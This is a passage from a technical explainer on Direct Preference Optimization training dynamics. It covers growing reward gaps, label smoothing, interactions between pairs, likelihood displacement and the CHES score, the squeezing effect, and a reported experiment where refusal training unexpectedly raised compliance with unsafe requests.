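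The shape of the curve is also hard to reconcile with the single-pair equation. A logarithmic curve with this effective beta that ends at 1,041 would have to reach roughly 900 within the first 50 steps. In a smaller DPO experiment with two responses per prompt, the gap had grown by only 11 at step 50 and by 156 at step 300. Under the single-pair equation growth always slows down, so six times as many steps should increase the change at most sixfold, but it increased about fourteenfold. A gradual increase in the learning rate over the first 50 steps probably explains part of this. A logarithmic curve fitted better than a straight line with 4 and 16 responses per prompt, but worse with 8.

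The optimiser is a likely reason for the faster growth. These runs used AdamW, a version of Adam, which divides the update to each network weight by a running average of that weight's recent gradient size. If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, the updates eventually return to nearly their old size. This largely cancels the shrinking of σ(−margin) that would make the growth logarithmic, so the gap can keep growing at an almost steady rate. Xu and colleagues treat Adam as a positive factor that changes the speed of the equation but not its resting points, so they claim only that DPO's gap is unbounded and IPO's is bounded. Their effective beta has to account for both this factor and the influence of pairs on one another.

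In a second experiment, the researchers added label smoothing to SimPO and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses.

| Smoothing (ε) | Predicted resting point | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1,605 |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1,264 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 |
| 0.10 | 22 | 455 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 341 |

The predicted order is again right, but the final values are 21 to 36 times the predictions. Xu and colleagues describe this as consistent with how the effective beta changes with dataset size, but on MATH the effective beta rose from beta/4.4 with 500 problems to beta/1.9 with the full set, so 60,000 pairs should have brought it even closer to beta. Units may explain some of the discrepancy, because SimPO divides by length. Its resting point is therefore a difference per token, and the corresponding gap between whole responses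 is much larger. Final values alone also can't show that the gap had stopped growing in the smoothed runs.

A bounded gap does not necessarily make a better model. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and measured its win rate against DPO trained on clean labels. With 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5%. Conservative DPO scored lower, at 43.9%, 36.6% and 29.9%, even though its smoothing matched the true flip rate, because smoothing limits the gap on correctly labelled pairs as much as on mislabelled ones. Their proposed method, which estimates a separate reliability for each pair and reduces the influence of labels that conflict with the trained model's preferences, scored between 53.4% and 55.1%.

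### How pairs affect one another

Because pairs share the network's weights, the equation for pair j in a dataset of N pairs has a term for every pair:

dg_j/dt = (beta/N) × sum over all pairs i of σ(−beta × g_i) × (v_i · v_j)

where v_i is the gradient of pair i's gap with respect to the network weights. In the simplified model that Cai and colleagues analyse, it is just the difference between the features of the chosen response and those of the rejected one. The dot product v_i · v_j is positive if a step that widens the gap for pair i also widens it for pair j, and negative if it narrows it.

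The factor σ(−beta × g_i) scales each pair's gradient, so one hard pair with no reward margin can count as much as 75 easy pairs with a margin of 5. As training makes more pairs easy, the remaining hard pairs come to dominate the gradient.

This also helps to explain the very large gaps. A pair whose factor is 10⁻⁴⁵ can no longer widen its own gap, but hard pairs can still widen that gap if their dot products with the pair are positive. The gradient in the main DPO run averaged about 20 in size over 2,000 steps, compared with 1.5 for SFT, which suggests that some pairs stayed hard for much of the run.

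Negative dot products can undo earlier progress. Xu and colleagues followed 50 hard pairs in the full MATH run and found four whose gap change rose above 100 and then fell back below it. They had predicted that such collapses would be more common when the loss gives more weight to the rejected response. But variants that gave it between a quarter and four fifths of its usual weight had more collapses, between 9 and 47.

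Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by approximating the network as linear near its starting point. This turns DPO into logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes. If some change to the network weights can rank every pair correctly, long training moves the weights towards the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. Only the pairs with that smallest margin, called support pairs, determine the direction. In an experiment with 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato calculated that at most 14 could be support pairs for GPT-2 Small and at most 11 for GPT-2 Medium.

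They also added up σ(−margin) over training for each of 1,000 pairs. If all pairs contributed equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the total. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the top 10% accounted for 12% after one epoch (one pass through the data) and 52% after three. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 11% to 44%. These pairs may be hard because they contain something useful to learn, or because their labels are wrong. *CompassDPO* (2026) addresses the second possibility by limiting how much any one pair can influence training.

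### A run on GPT-2 Medium

Sasaki and Sato also recorded the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses, which the gap alone does not show. They trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on 100 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and averaged the values over those pairs.

| Epoch | Chosen log-likelihood | Rejected log-likelihood | Gap |
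|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap widened by 117 because the rejected responses lost 178 units of log-likelihood while the chosen responses lost 61. In the two-response model, the chosen response cannot fall like this. The next section discusses the causes of the fall.

The gap's growth slowed from 0.43 units per epoch over the first 99 epochs to 0.08 over the next 900. The second increase was still 1.8 times as large as the first, whereas growth in proportion to the logarithm of the epoch number would have made it half as large. The single-pair equation fits both increases if the effective beta is about 0.03. This only weakly supports the equation, because beta and the time scale can both be adjusted to match just two increases. A thousand epochs on 100 pairs is far more repetition than developers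 normally use, so the run is better evidence of the direction of the changes than of their usual size.

### Beta, training length and early stopping

Beta determines how far the gap must widen before a pair counts as learned. To reach a reward margin of 3, where σ(−margin) has fallen to 0.05, the gap must widen by 30 with beta at 0.1 and by 300 with beta at 0.01. A smaller beta also shrinks the initial gradient, but Adam largely cancels this constant factor. Yang and colleagues show that a large beta makes the loss behave more like a hard threshold, with a large gradient on one side and almost none on the other.

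With one-sided labels, the gap has no stopping point, whatever the value of beta. Label smoothing creates one that depends on beta. At ε = 0.05, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the stopping point from 29 to 294.

A given value of beta has a different effect in SimPO than in DPO, because SimPO multiplies beta by the average log-likelihood per token. *SimPO* reports that a beta of 10 worked better in some settings. For a 300-token response, this is equivalent to multiplying the total log-likelihood by only 0.033. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes SimPO as highly sensitive to beta and removes beta from the loss. Its loss compares a bounded ratio of rewards with a target, and pairs whose ratio is beyond the target contribute almost no gradient.

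If there is no value at which the gap settles, its final size depends on how long training lasts and how large the training steps are. Many developers lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of a run, as Xu and colleagues did. A gap that levels off in the last few hundred steps may therefore reflect the learning-rate schedule rather than convergence.

Early stopping ends training before the gap becomes too wide, but neither the loss nor the reward margin shows when to stop, because both can keep improving after the model has started to get worse. On AIME, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between the change in the gap and accuracy. Accuracy was highest when the gap had widened by about 10 to 30 (a reward margin of 1 to 3 at their beta), then declined. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares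 16 combinations of beta, learning rate and number of steps on a benchmark of tasks such as airline and retail customer service. In these runs, a positive implicit reward for the chosen response was a better guide to which saved model to keep than the reward margin or the share of pairs ranked correctly.

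## Why does the chosen response often become less likely?

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the rejected response less likely, but the chosen response depends on the same weights. When the two responses depend on them in much the same way, this adjustment can make both less likely.

Razin and colleagues define likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after training. Displacement has occurred if the preference loss has fallen and

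average of log π_after(chosen | x) < average of log π_before(chosen | x)

with both averages taken over the pairs in the dataset. They use the same comparison, without the averages, for a single pair. A dataset can therefore show displacement even though some of its chosen responses have become more likely. The effect is well documented: *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers when describing DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero.

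### One gradient step

Let g₊ be the gradient of the chosen log-likelihood and g₋ the gradient of the rejected one. By the gradient formula given earlier, a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by C × (g₊ − g₋), where C = η × beta × σ(−margin). For a small step, the change in a log-likelihood is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the change in the weights. This gives the two equations that Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call gradient entanglement:

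change in chosen log-likelihood ≈ C × (|g₊|² − g₊ · g₋)

change in rejected log-likelihood ≈ C × (g₊ · g₋ − |g₋|²)

The squared length |g₊|² is the effect of the upward push on the chosen response. The dot product g₊ · g₋ measures how much the push against the rejected response also affects the chosen one. The table shows three invented cases, with C set to 1.

| Squared length of g₊ | Dot product g₊ · g₋ | Squared length of g₋ | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
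|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9 | +3 | −8 | +11 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The middle row shows likelihood displacement, with the chosen response falling by 1, the rejected one falling by 4, and the gap growing by 3. In the last row both responses become more likely, which is a problem if the aim was to stop the model from producing the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues observed both patterns when training on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. The gap grows in all three rows because its change is C × |g₊ − g₋|², which cannot be negative.

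Overlap alone is not enough to make the chosen response fall. The dot product is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so the chosen response falls only if

cosine > length of g₊ / length of g₋

In the middle row, the chosen gradient has length 2, the rejected gradient has length 3, and the cosine between them is 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.67, so the chosen response becomes less likely. If the gradients had equal lengths, this could not happen, however similar their directions were. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient was often longer.

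The softmax function may explain why the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability, g₋, can be larger than that of the chosen response, g₊. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one probability p, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to the two scores has length √2 × (1 − p). This is 0.71 at p = 0.5 but only 0.014 at p = 0.99, so tokens the model already expects add very little to the gradient. Developers often run SFT on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes those tokens more likely and so shrinks g₊. A long rejected response also has more tokens that contribute to g₋.

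These equations hold for a small step on one pair with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so in most real runs the dot products indicate the likely direction of the change but not its exact size.

### Shared tokens

An early explanation for why the two gradients overlap was that the chosen and rejected responses are too similar. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several groups have blamed pairs of similar responses but have measured similarity in different ways. In their 2024 paper on the Smaug models, Pal and colleagues used edit distance, the number of token changes that turn one response into the other. They observed that the chosen response became less likely when this distance was small.

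Yuan and colleagues analysed, token by token, how training affects two responses that differ in one word, such as "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative sentiment based on my judgement". Any tokens before the differing word have the same context in both responses, so the push to make the chosen response more likely and the push to make the rejected one less likely cancel out. At the differing word, the two pushes act on different tokens, and the chosen word becomes more likely.

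The chosen response loses likelihood at the tokens after that word. Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative", with only one alternative token. The model is less sure of the token in the rejected response, so the gradient there is larger, and it pushes the token's score down more than the chosen response pushes it up. If the token's scores in the two contexts move together, its log-probability in the chosen response falls by 0.06, in units of C. The gain at the differing word is 1 if the model initially gave "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, so seventeen such later tokens are enough to outweigh it.

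This result assumes that the shared tokens are at least as predictable after the chosen word as after the rejected one, an assumption Yuan and colleagues take from Pal and colleagues. If the tokens were more predictable after the rejected word, then by the same calculation training would make them more likely in the chosen response.

To test the theory, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the chosen response. They varied only the wording around the label. The chosen response became more likely when each response was a single word. It became less likely when both responses ended in "sentiment", and its likelihood fell further when they ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The cosine between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses was negative for the single words and rose with the length of the shared ending.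 Within the longer responses, the cosine was negative for the label tokens, "positive" and "negative", but close to 1 for some of the shared tokens.

Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, however. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, using single-token responses with no tokens in common, such as "Yes" and "No". In every run, the chosen token's probability still dropped by at least 0.21 at some point in training.

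### The geometry of embeddings

The two results differ because Yuan and colleagues, in their proof for single tokens, freeze the hidden embedding (the list of numbers that summarises the text so far) and train only the output matrix, which has one vector per token. If the model initially spreads its probability evenly over M tokens and the hidden embedding is h, the dot product of the chosen and rejected gradients is −|h|²/M, and each gradient's squared length is |h|² × (M − 1)/M. The chosen token's log-probability must then rise by C × |h|².

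Razin and colleagues let the hidden embedding change as well. A real network computes it from millions of weights, which is too complicated to analyse directly, so they treat every hidden embedding as a set of numbers that training can adjust freely. Theorists call this simplification the unconstrained features model. Write w₊ and w₋ for the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, p₊ and p₋ for their probabilities, and w̄ for the average output vector of all tokens, weighted by probability. With its terms collected, their single-token result says that the chosen log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

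(w₊ − w̄) · (w₊ − w₋) + (1 − p₊ + p₋) × |h|²

The second term comes from changes to the output vectors and is never negative, but the first comes from changes to the hidden embedding and can be negative. Training moves the hidden embedding in the direction w₊ − w₋, which raises the chosen token's score relative to the rejected token's. This also changes every other token's score by an amount that depends on how well that token's vector aligns with w₊ − w₋, and some tokens may gain more than the chosen one.

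In the invented example below, the output vectors of three tokens lie on a line, with the rejected token at 0, the chosen token at 1 and a third token at 3. The squared length of h is 0.5.

| Token | Position | Probability | Change from moving the hidden embedding | Change from moving the output vectors | Total change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 1 | 60% | −0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
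| Rejected | 0 | 10% | −1.50 | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| Third token | 3 | 30% | +1.50 | −0.25 | +1.25 |

The gap grows by 2, as the loss requires, but the chosen and rejected tokens both lose probability to the third. Here the chosen token's probability falls because a likely alternative lies further along the direction of training. It can also fall because w₊ and w₋ are similar, which makes the dot product w₊ · w₋ large and the first term of the formula smaller.

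If the hidden embedding is frozen, only the second term remains, so the chosen token can't become less likely, which agrees with Yuan and colleagues. Razin and colleagues use this to argue against explaining the drop by the squeezing effect, in which probability moves towards already likely outputs. The original analysis of that effect also froze the hidden embedding.

Longer responses have one hidden embedding for each token position. For these, Razin and colleagues find a further contribution that depends on two sets of dot products. One set compares the hidden embeddings of the chosen response with those of the rejected response, and the other compares the chosen response's hidden embeddings with one another. Each dot product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked,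 so they set them all to 1. This gives the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − |S₊|²

where S₊ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and S₋ is the corresponding sum for the rejected response. In words, the score is the similarity of the two sums minus the squared length of the chosen sum. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen log-likelihood.

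The CHES formula is the one-step change in the chosen log-likelihood with the sign reversed and S₊ and S₋ in place of g₊ and g₋. With the earlier values of 5 for the dot product and 4 for the squared length, the score is 1, so the chosen response should become less likely. Unlike the gradients, the score requires only one pass of the data through the model and no training. However, it reflects which tokens the responses contain only through their effect on the hidden embeddings.

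### Does the CHES score predict displacement?

Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model and dataset, they ranked the pairs by score and took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles: the lowest, the 25th, the 50th, the 75th and the highest. They then trained the model with DPO on each subset separately and measured how the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses in that subset changed.

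On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher CHES percentiles always had larger drops in the likelihood of their chosen responses, for every model. In the lowest-scoring subsets, the chosen responses became more likely. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

The researchers repeated the procedure with two simpler measures of similarity, length-adjusted edit distance and the dot product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. Neither predicted displacement. In almost all of these subsets, the chosen responses became more likely on average, and the few decreases were small. Edit distance may still matter when responses differ by a word or two, as in the tweet experiment, but such pairs are probably rare in datasets where each response was written separately.

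The CHES score depends heavily on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive. If every dot product were 1, a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200 would give a score of 100 × 200 − 100 × 100, or 10,000. Swapping the lengths would give 200 × 100 − 200 × 200, or −20,000. Razin and colleagues noticed that the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs, while the chosen response was often longer in low-scoring pairs.

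Length could therefore account for part of the score's success. It may well be a real cause, since a longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient, but the test does not separate the effect of length from that of similarity in content. Comparing the score with the difference in length alone would help separate them.

Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalised score, which replaces the sums with averages over token positions:

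length-normalised CHES = (average₊ · average₋) − |average₊|²

If every dot product equals 1, this score is zero regardless of the responses' lengths. In the experiments on refusing unsafe requests, it still tended to rank pairs of two refusals, or two non-refusals, above pairs with one of each. So the hidden embeddings seem to capture some similarity in content that length does not explain.

### A few tokens can account for much of the fall

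A response's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a large fall can come from a small loss at every token or a huge loss at one. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) measured the change at each token after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Most tokens' log-probabilities rose or fell by less than 2.5. In each response, the log-probability of the token that fell furthest typically dropped by about 10, making that token about 22,000 times less likely in its context.

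If the log-probability of one token in a 300-token response falls by about 10, the total falls as much as if every token had lost 0.033. The rest of the response can be almost unaffected. Im and colleagues suggest this as a reason why DPO can improve a model's writing while its chosen responses become less likely.

They attribute the outliers to unlikely tokens, whose gradients they describe as inversely proportional to the tokens' probability. For a softmax model, this overstates the effect. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has a norm of at most √2, so it is hardly larger for a token with a probability of one in ten million than for one with a probability of 1%. The large difference is between unlikely tokens and those the model predicts confidently, which have almost no gradient.

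### Does the KL divergence force the chosen response down?

Rafailov and colleagues gave a quite different explanation in *From r to Q* (2024), where they argued that likelihoods should be expected to fall under DPO. They start from an identity about responses drawn from the reference model:

average implicit reward, over responses drawn from π_ref = −beta × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This follows from the definition of the KL divergence. (The average here is over the reference model's responses, whereas the penalty in reinforcement learning averages over the trained model's.) The divergence is positive whenever the two models differ, so the average on the left must be negative. This means that the responses the reference model tends to produce must become less likely on average.

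The identity holds for any change to the model, including more SFT, so it is not specific to DPO. It also concerns all the reference model's responses, of which the chosen ones are a selected part. If both responses in each pair are fresh samples from the reference model, the identity gives

average chosen implicit reward = ½ × average reward margin − beta × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

With an average margin of 2 and beta at 0.1, the chosen responses fall on average only if the divergence exceeds 10.

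The earlier example with three possible answers shows that chosen responses need not become less likely on average. The reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and the optimal model gave them 80%, 16% and 4%. The average implicit reward over the reference model's answers is −0.61, as the identity requires. But if each pair contains two different answers drawn from the reference model, and the better one is always chosen, the average implicit reward of the chosen answers is +0.21.

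Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the identity alone doesn't make the chosen responses less likely, so they add the condition that the reference model comes from SFT on only the chosen responses, as it often does. If SFT reproduces the distribution of those responses, they are typical samples from the reference model, so their average implicit reward must become negative. This argument is valid, but it requires the reference model to match that distribution closely, and ordinary SFT on a limited dataset only approximates it.

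They tested the prediction on TL;DR with Pythia 2.8B. With SFT before DPO, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Without SFT, the chosen implicit reward stayed above zero. The result fits the KL argument, but it also fits the gradient calculation, since SFT on the chosen responses shortens g₊. SFT can't be necessary for displacement, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had not been through SFT.

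### True and implied winning rates

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a condition that seems to rule out displacement in most datasets. They compare each response's true winning rate with its implied winning rate. The true rate is the average probability that judges prefer the response to the ones it is paired with. The implied rate is the same average calculated from the model's implicit rewards. By their theorem, a response becomes more likely after one gradient step if its true rate is above its implied rate, and less likely if it is below.

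Suppose a response wins two of its three comparisons, so its winning rate in the data is 67%. Before training, all implicit rewards are zero and the implied winning rate is 50%, so training makes the response more likely. If training overshoots and the implied rate reaches 80%, the response becomes less likely again.

Most datasets have only one pair per prompt, so each chosen response has won its only comparison. Its win rate in the data is 100%, and the implied rate, σ(margin), is always lower. By this condition, every training step should make every chosen response more likely.

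This holds even when the two responses are almost equally good, since a label records only which one was preferred. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives the example of a pair with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91. If these were Bradley-Terry rewards, judges would prefer the chosen response only 51% of the time, just above the initial implied rate.

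The theorem fails to predict displacement because its formula for the change in a response's likelihood includes only that response's own gradient. It leaves out the effects of updates for other responses, including the rejected one in the same pair. When Kim and colleagues took a step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed, as predicted. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely, though it was not in the data. When they took one step on the whole dataset, many of the chosen responses became less likely, which they attribute to correlations in meaning between responses.

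Adding the missing terms gives a counterpart to the earlier equation for the gap in a dataset of N pairs. For the chosen response in pair j,

change in chosen log-likelihood ≈ (η × beta / N) × sum over all pairs i of σ(−margin_i) × (g₊ⱼ · g₊ᵢ − g₊ⱼ · g₋ᵢ)

Training on one pair makes another pair's chosen response less likely if that response has more in common with the first pair's rejected response than with its chosen one. Suppose a chosen response's own pair contributes +3 and 20 other pairs contribute −0.2 each. The total is −1, so the response becomes less likely even though training on its own pair makes it more likely.

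Training on additional pairs can make a chosen response less likely. Razin and colleagues describe an obvious case, in which the response chosen for one prompt is rejected for another, and prove that the effect can also occur without such a contradiction. This helps explain why Tajwar and colleagues observed worse displacement with more training examples. They also suggested limited model capacity as a cause, but displacement also occurs in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single pair.

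### Which explanations are compatible?

The explanations based on shared tokens and on embeddings both concern why g₊ · g₋ is large. They conflict only if one takes edit distance as a general measure of similarity, a use that the tests on UltraFeedback don't support. The winning-rate condition is compatible with both explanations once its formula includes the effects of other responses. In its original form, the condition predicts the opposite of displacement for a dataset with one pair per prompt.

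The KL identity is compatible with every other explanation because it is true of any two models. It limits how the likelihood of the reference model's responses can change as a whole, while the gradients determine which of those responses become less likely. But when the reference model closely matches the chosen responses, the identity alone is enough to predict that they will become less likely.

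Another proposed cause, from Im and colleagues, is that the loss omits the normalising term Z(x). But the earlier comparison of two models with the same loss showed that this omission allows the chosen response to become more likely just as readily as less likely. Something else must determine the direction, such as the relative lengths of the gradients.

They also argue that no existing explanation covers both losses with a reference model, such as DPO, and losses without one, such as SimPO. That seems too pessimistic about gradient overlap. Yuan and colleagues derive a general version of the one-step equation,

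change in chosen log-likelihood ≈ η × (d₊ × |g₊|² − d₋ × g₊ · g₋)

where d₊ and d₋ depend on the loss. In DPO they are equal. In SimPO, d₊/d₋ is the length of the rejected response divided by the length of the chosen one. If the rejected response is twice as long, the dot product must therefore exceed 2 × |g₊|² before the chosen response falls. In the earlier example, with a dot product of 5 and a squared length of 4, the chosen response would rise under SimPO and fall under DPO.

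## Where does the lost probability go, and when does it do harm?

The lost probability goes to whichever responses the weight update favours, and the harm depends on how those responses compare with the chosen one. Often they are similar answers in different words, and the shift does little harm. But they can also have the opposite meaning. In one experiment, training a model to refuse unsafe requests made it comply with them more often.

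A long chosen or rejected response loses almost no probability itself. If its log-likelihood falls from −200 to −210, it loses a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The larger effect comes from the many similar responses whose probabilities change in the same update. For instance, a model's chance of refusing a request is the sum of the probabilities of every possible refusal. One refusal can become a billion times less likely without noticeably changing that sum, provided other refusals gain the probability it loses.

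The DPO loss does not control where the lost probability goes, as the earlier example with three answers showed. Kim and colleagues prove this in general. If a model minimises the loss, multiplying the probabilities of all the compared responses to a prompt by the same factor gives another model that minimises it, however the remaining probability is distributed among other responses.

### Benign and catastrophic displacement

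Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. Both kinds appeared in the single-token experiments described earlier, where the prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement. Each run consisted of 100 DPO steps on one prompt, after one epoch of SFT. They did ten runs for each pair of answers and discarded any in which the loss rose at some step.

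Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. The table shows which tokens had gained the most probability since the start of training in the eight runs that were kept. The model treats a word with a space in front of it as a different token from the same word without the space.

| Step | Token | Average gain in probability | Runs with this token in the top three |
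|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Yes" | 0.40 | 8 |
| 5 | "yes" after a space | 0.30 | 4 |
| 5 | "No" | 0.27 | 4 |
| 5 | "Yes" after a space | 0.18 | 5 |
| 25 | "no" after a space | 0.90 | 8 |
| 25 | "No" after a space | 0.09 | 8 |
| 100 | "No" after a space | 0.44 | 8 |
| 100 | "no" after a space | 0.40 | 8 |

After 5 steps, the model had shifted towards the opposite of the answer it was being trained to give. By step 25, nearly all the probability was on other forms of "no", so the displacement had changed from catastrophic to benign. The early phase may still be more relevant in practice, since developers usually train on each pair a few times rather than 100 times in a row.

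The fall from 0.85 to 0.01 is the largest between any two points in a run. It may differ from the change between start and end, because the chosen token's probability can rise before it falls. With "Yes" preferred to "No", the same model's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to 0.27, but at step 100 it was still 0.18 higher on average than before training. Comparing only the start and end would show no displacement in this case.

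A token with the opposite meaning can gain probability because training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the subtraction probably removes much of what they share, and what remains may point towards "Yes" as easily as towards "No". Razin and colleagues split this direction into a part along the chosen token's vector and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles was longer for every pair they measured. For "No" and "Never", it was 2.26 against 1.62 in OLMo-1B and 3.14 against 0.16 in Gemma-2B. Gemma-2B had the more lopsided split but shifted less towards "yes", with forms of that word among the top three gains at step 5 in at most three of ten runs. So these lengths don't predict how much probability an opposite answer will gain.

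### A model trained to refuse complies more often

The same researchers then tested full-length responses with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both models already refused many unsafe requests, and the researchers wanted to make them refuse more. They kept 435 of the 450 unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used 85% of those for training. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers always chose a refusal over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to pick the better response when both were of the same type.

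For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs train the model towards the refusal wording that the reward model scores higher, but they contain no compliant response for training to make less likely. After one epoch of DPO, refusal rates had dropped sharply on the training prompts and by similar amounts on the test prompts.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO | Average change in chosen log-likelihood |
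|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% | −48.1 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% | −59.2 |

Llama therefore complied with 66.6% of unsafe requests after DPO, up from 25.6% before. For example, it had refused in both of its sampled responses to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after DPO it wrote the email. Nothing in this dataset rewarded helpfulness, so the trade-off between helpfulness and safety that is common in safety training probably doesn't explain the increase.

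Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model led to similar results, so the reward model's tie-breaking was not responsible for the drop in refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered the refusal rate about as much as training on the full dataset. The result for non-refusals is less surprising, because even the chosen response in those pairs complies with the request.

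When both responses in a pair are refusals, they often begin with the same few words, such as "I cannot". The upward and downward pushes on these shared words cancel, as the analysis of shared tokens showed, so the loss doesn't counteract updates for later tokens that happen to lower the opening's probability. This may matter because a model that doesn't start with "I cannot" is much more likely to comply.

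The experiment probably shows a severe case, because the researchers tried five learning rates for each dataset and chose the largest one that still lowered the loss by the end of training. A lower learning rate might have moved less probability away from refusals.

### Three ways to prevent the drop

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added an SFT term for the chosen response to the loss. The second replaced the models' own responses with responses written by other models and labelled by people, always pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, whose two responses had the least similar hidden embeddings.

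| Training | Change in chosen log-likelihood, Gemma | Change in chosen log-likelihood, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

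Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did, even though the chosen responses still became much less likely. The probability they lost presumably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign. Judging filtering by the chosen log-likelihood would have been misleading, since it looks almost as bad as ordinary DPO by that measure. The likelihoods followed the same pattern when IPO replaced DPO.

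Filtering also reduced the amount of training, which complicates the comparison. The original training set had about 370 pairs, so 5% is about 18. With the published settings, that is less than one batch of 32, so one epoch would be a single weight update, compared with about twelve for the full dataset. Less training could explain why filtering avoided most of the damage, but it wouldn't explain why refusals became more frequent than before. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would help separate the effect of less training from the effect of which pairs were kept, but this was not one of the four conditions. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

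A simpler filter might also be enough for this task. Most low-scoring pairs contained one refusal and one non-refusal, so the researchers could have selected such pairs directly from the judge model's labels. The score would be more useful where no label captures the property that matters. Training on the human-labelled pairs used one fifth of the learning rate used for the original pairs, so its success may not be due entirely to the clearer contrast.

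### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second way probability can shift to unintended outputs, which they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an output that is already unlikely, most of the probability that moves goes to the output that was already most likely, and nearly all other outputs become less likely.

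It follows from the softmax function. Suppose training pushes down one token with a step of size s, and can adjust each token's score directly. The scores then change as follows:

score of the pushed-down token: −s × (1 − its probability)

score of any other token: +s × its probability

A token with a probability of 70% therefore gains 0.7 × s in score, while one with 9% gains only 0.09 × s. After the softmax, the second token is less likely than before. In the invented example below, s is 1.

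| Token | Before | After pushing D down | After pushing B down | After pushing C up and D down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 80.3% | 87.7% | 61.0% |
| B | 20.0% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 17.4% |
| C | 9.0% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 21.3% |
| D | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Pushing D down takes only 0.8 percentage points from D, but A gains 10.3. The other 9.5 points come from B and C, which the training step did not target. C loses more than a third of its probability, even if it is a good answer. Pushing down B, a more likely token, also favours A, but 14.4 of the 17.7 points that A gains come from B itself.

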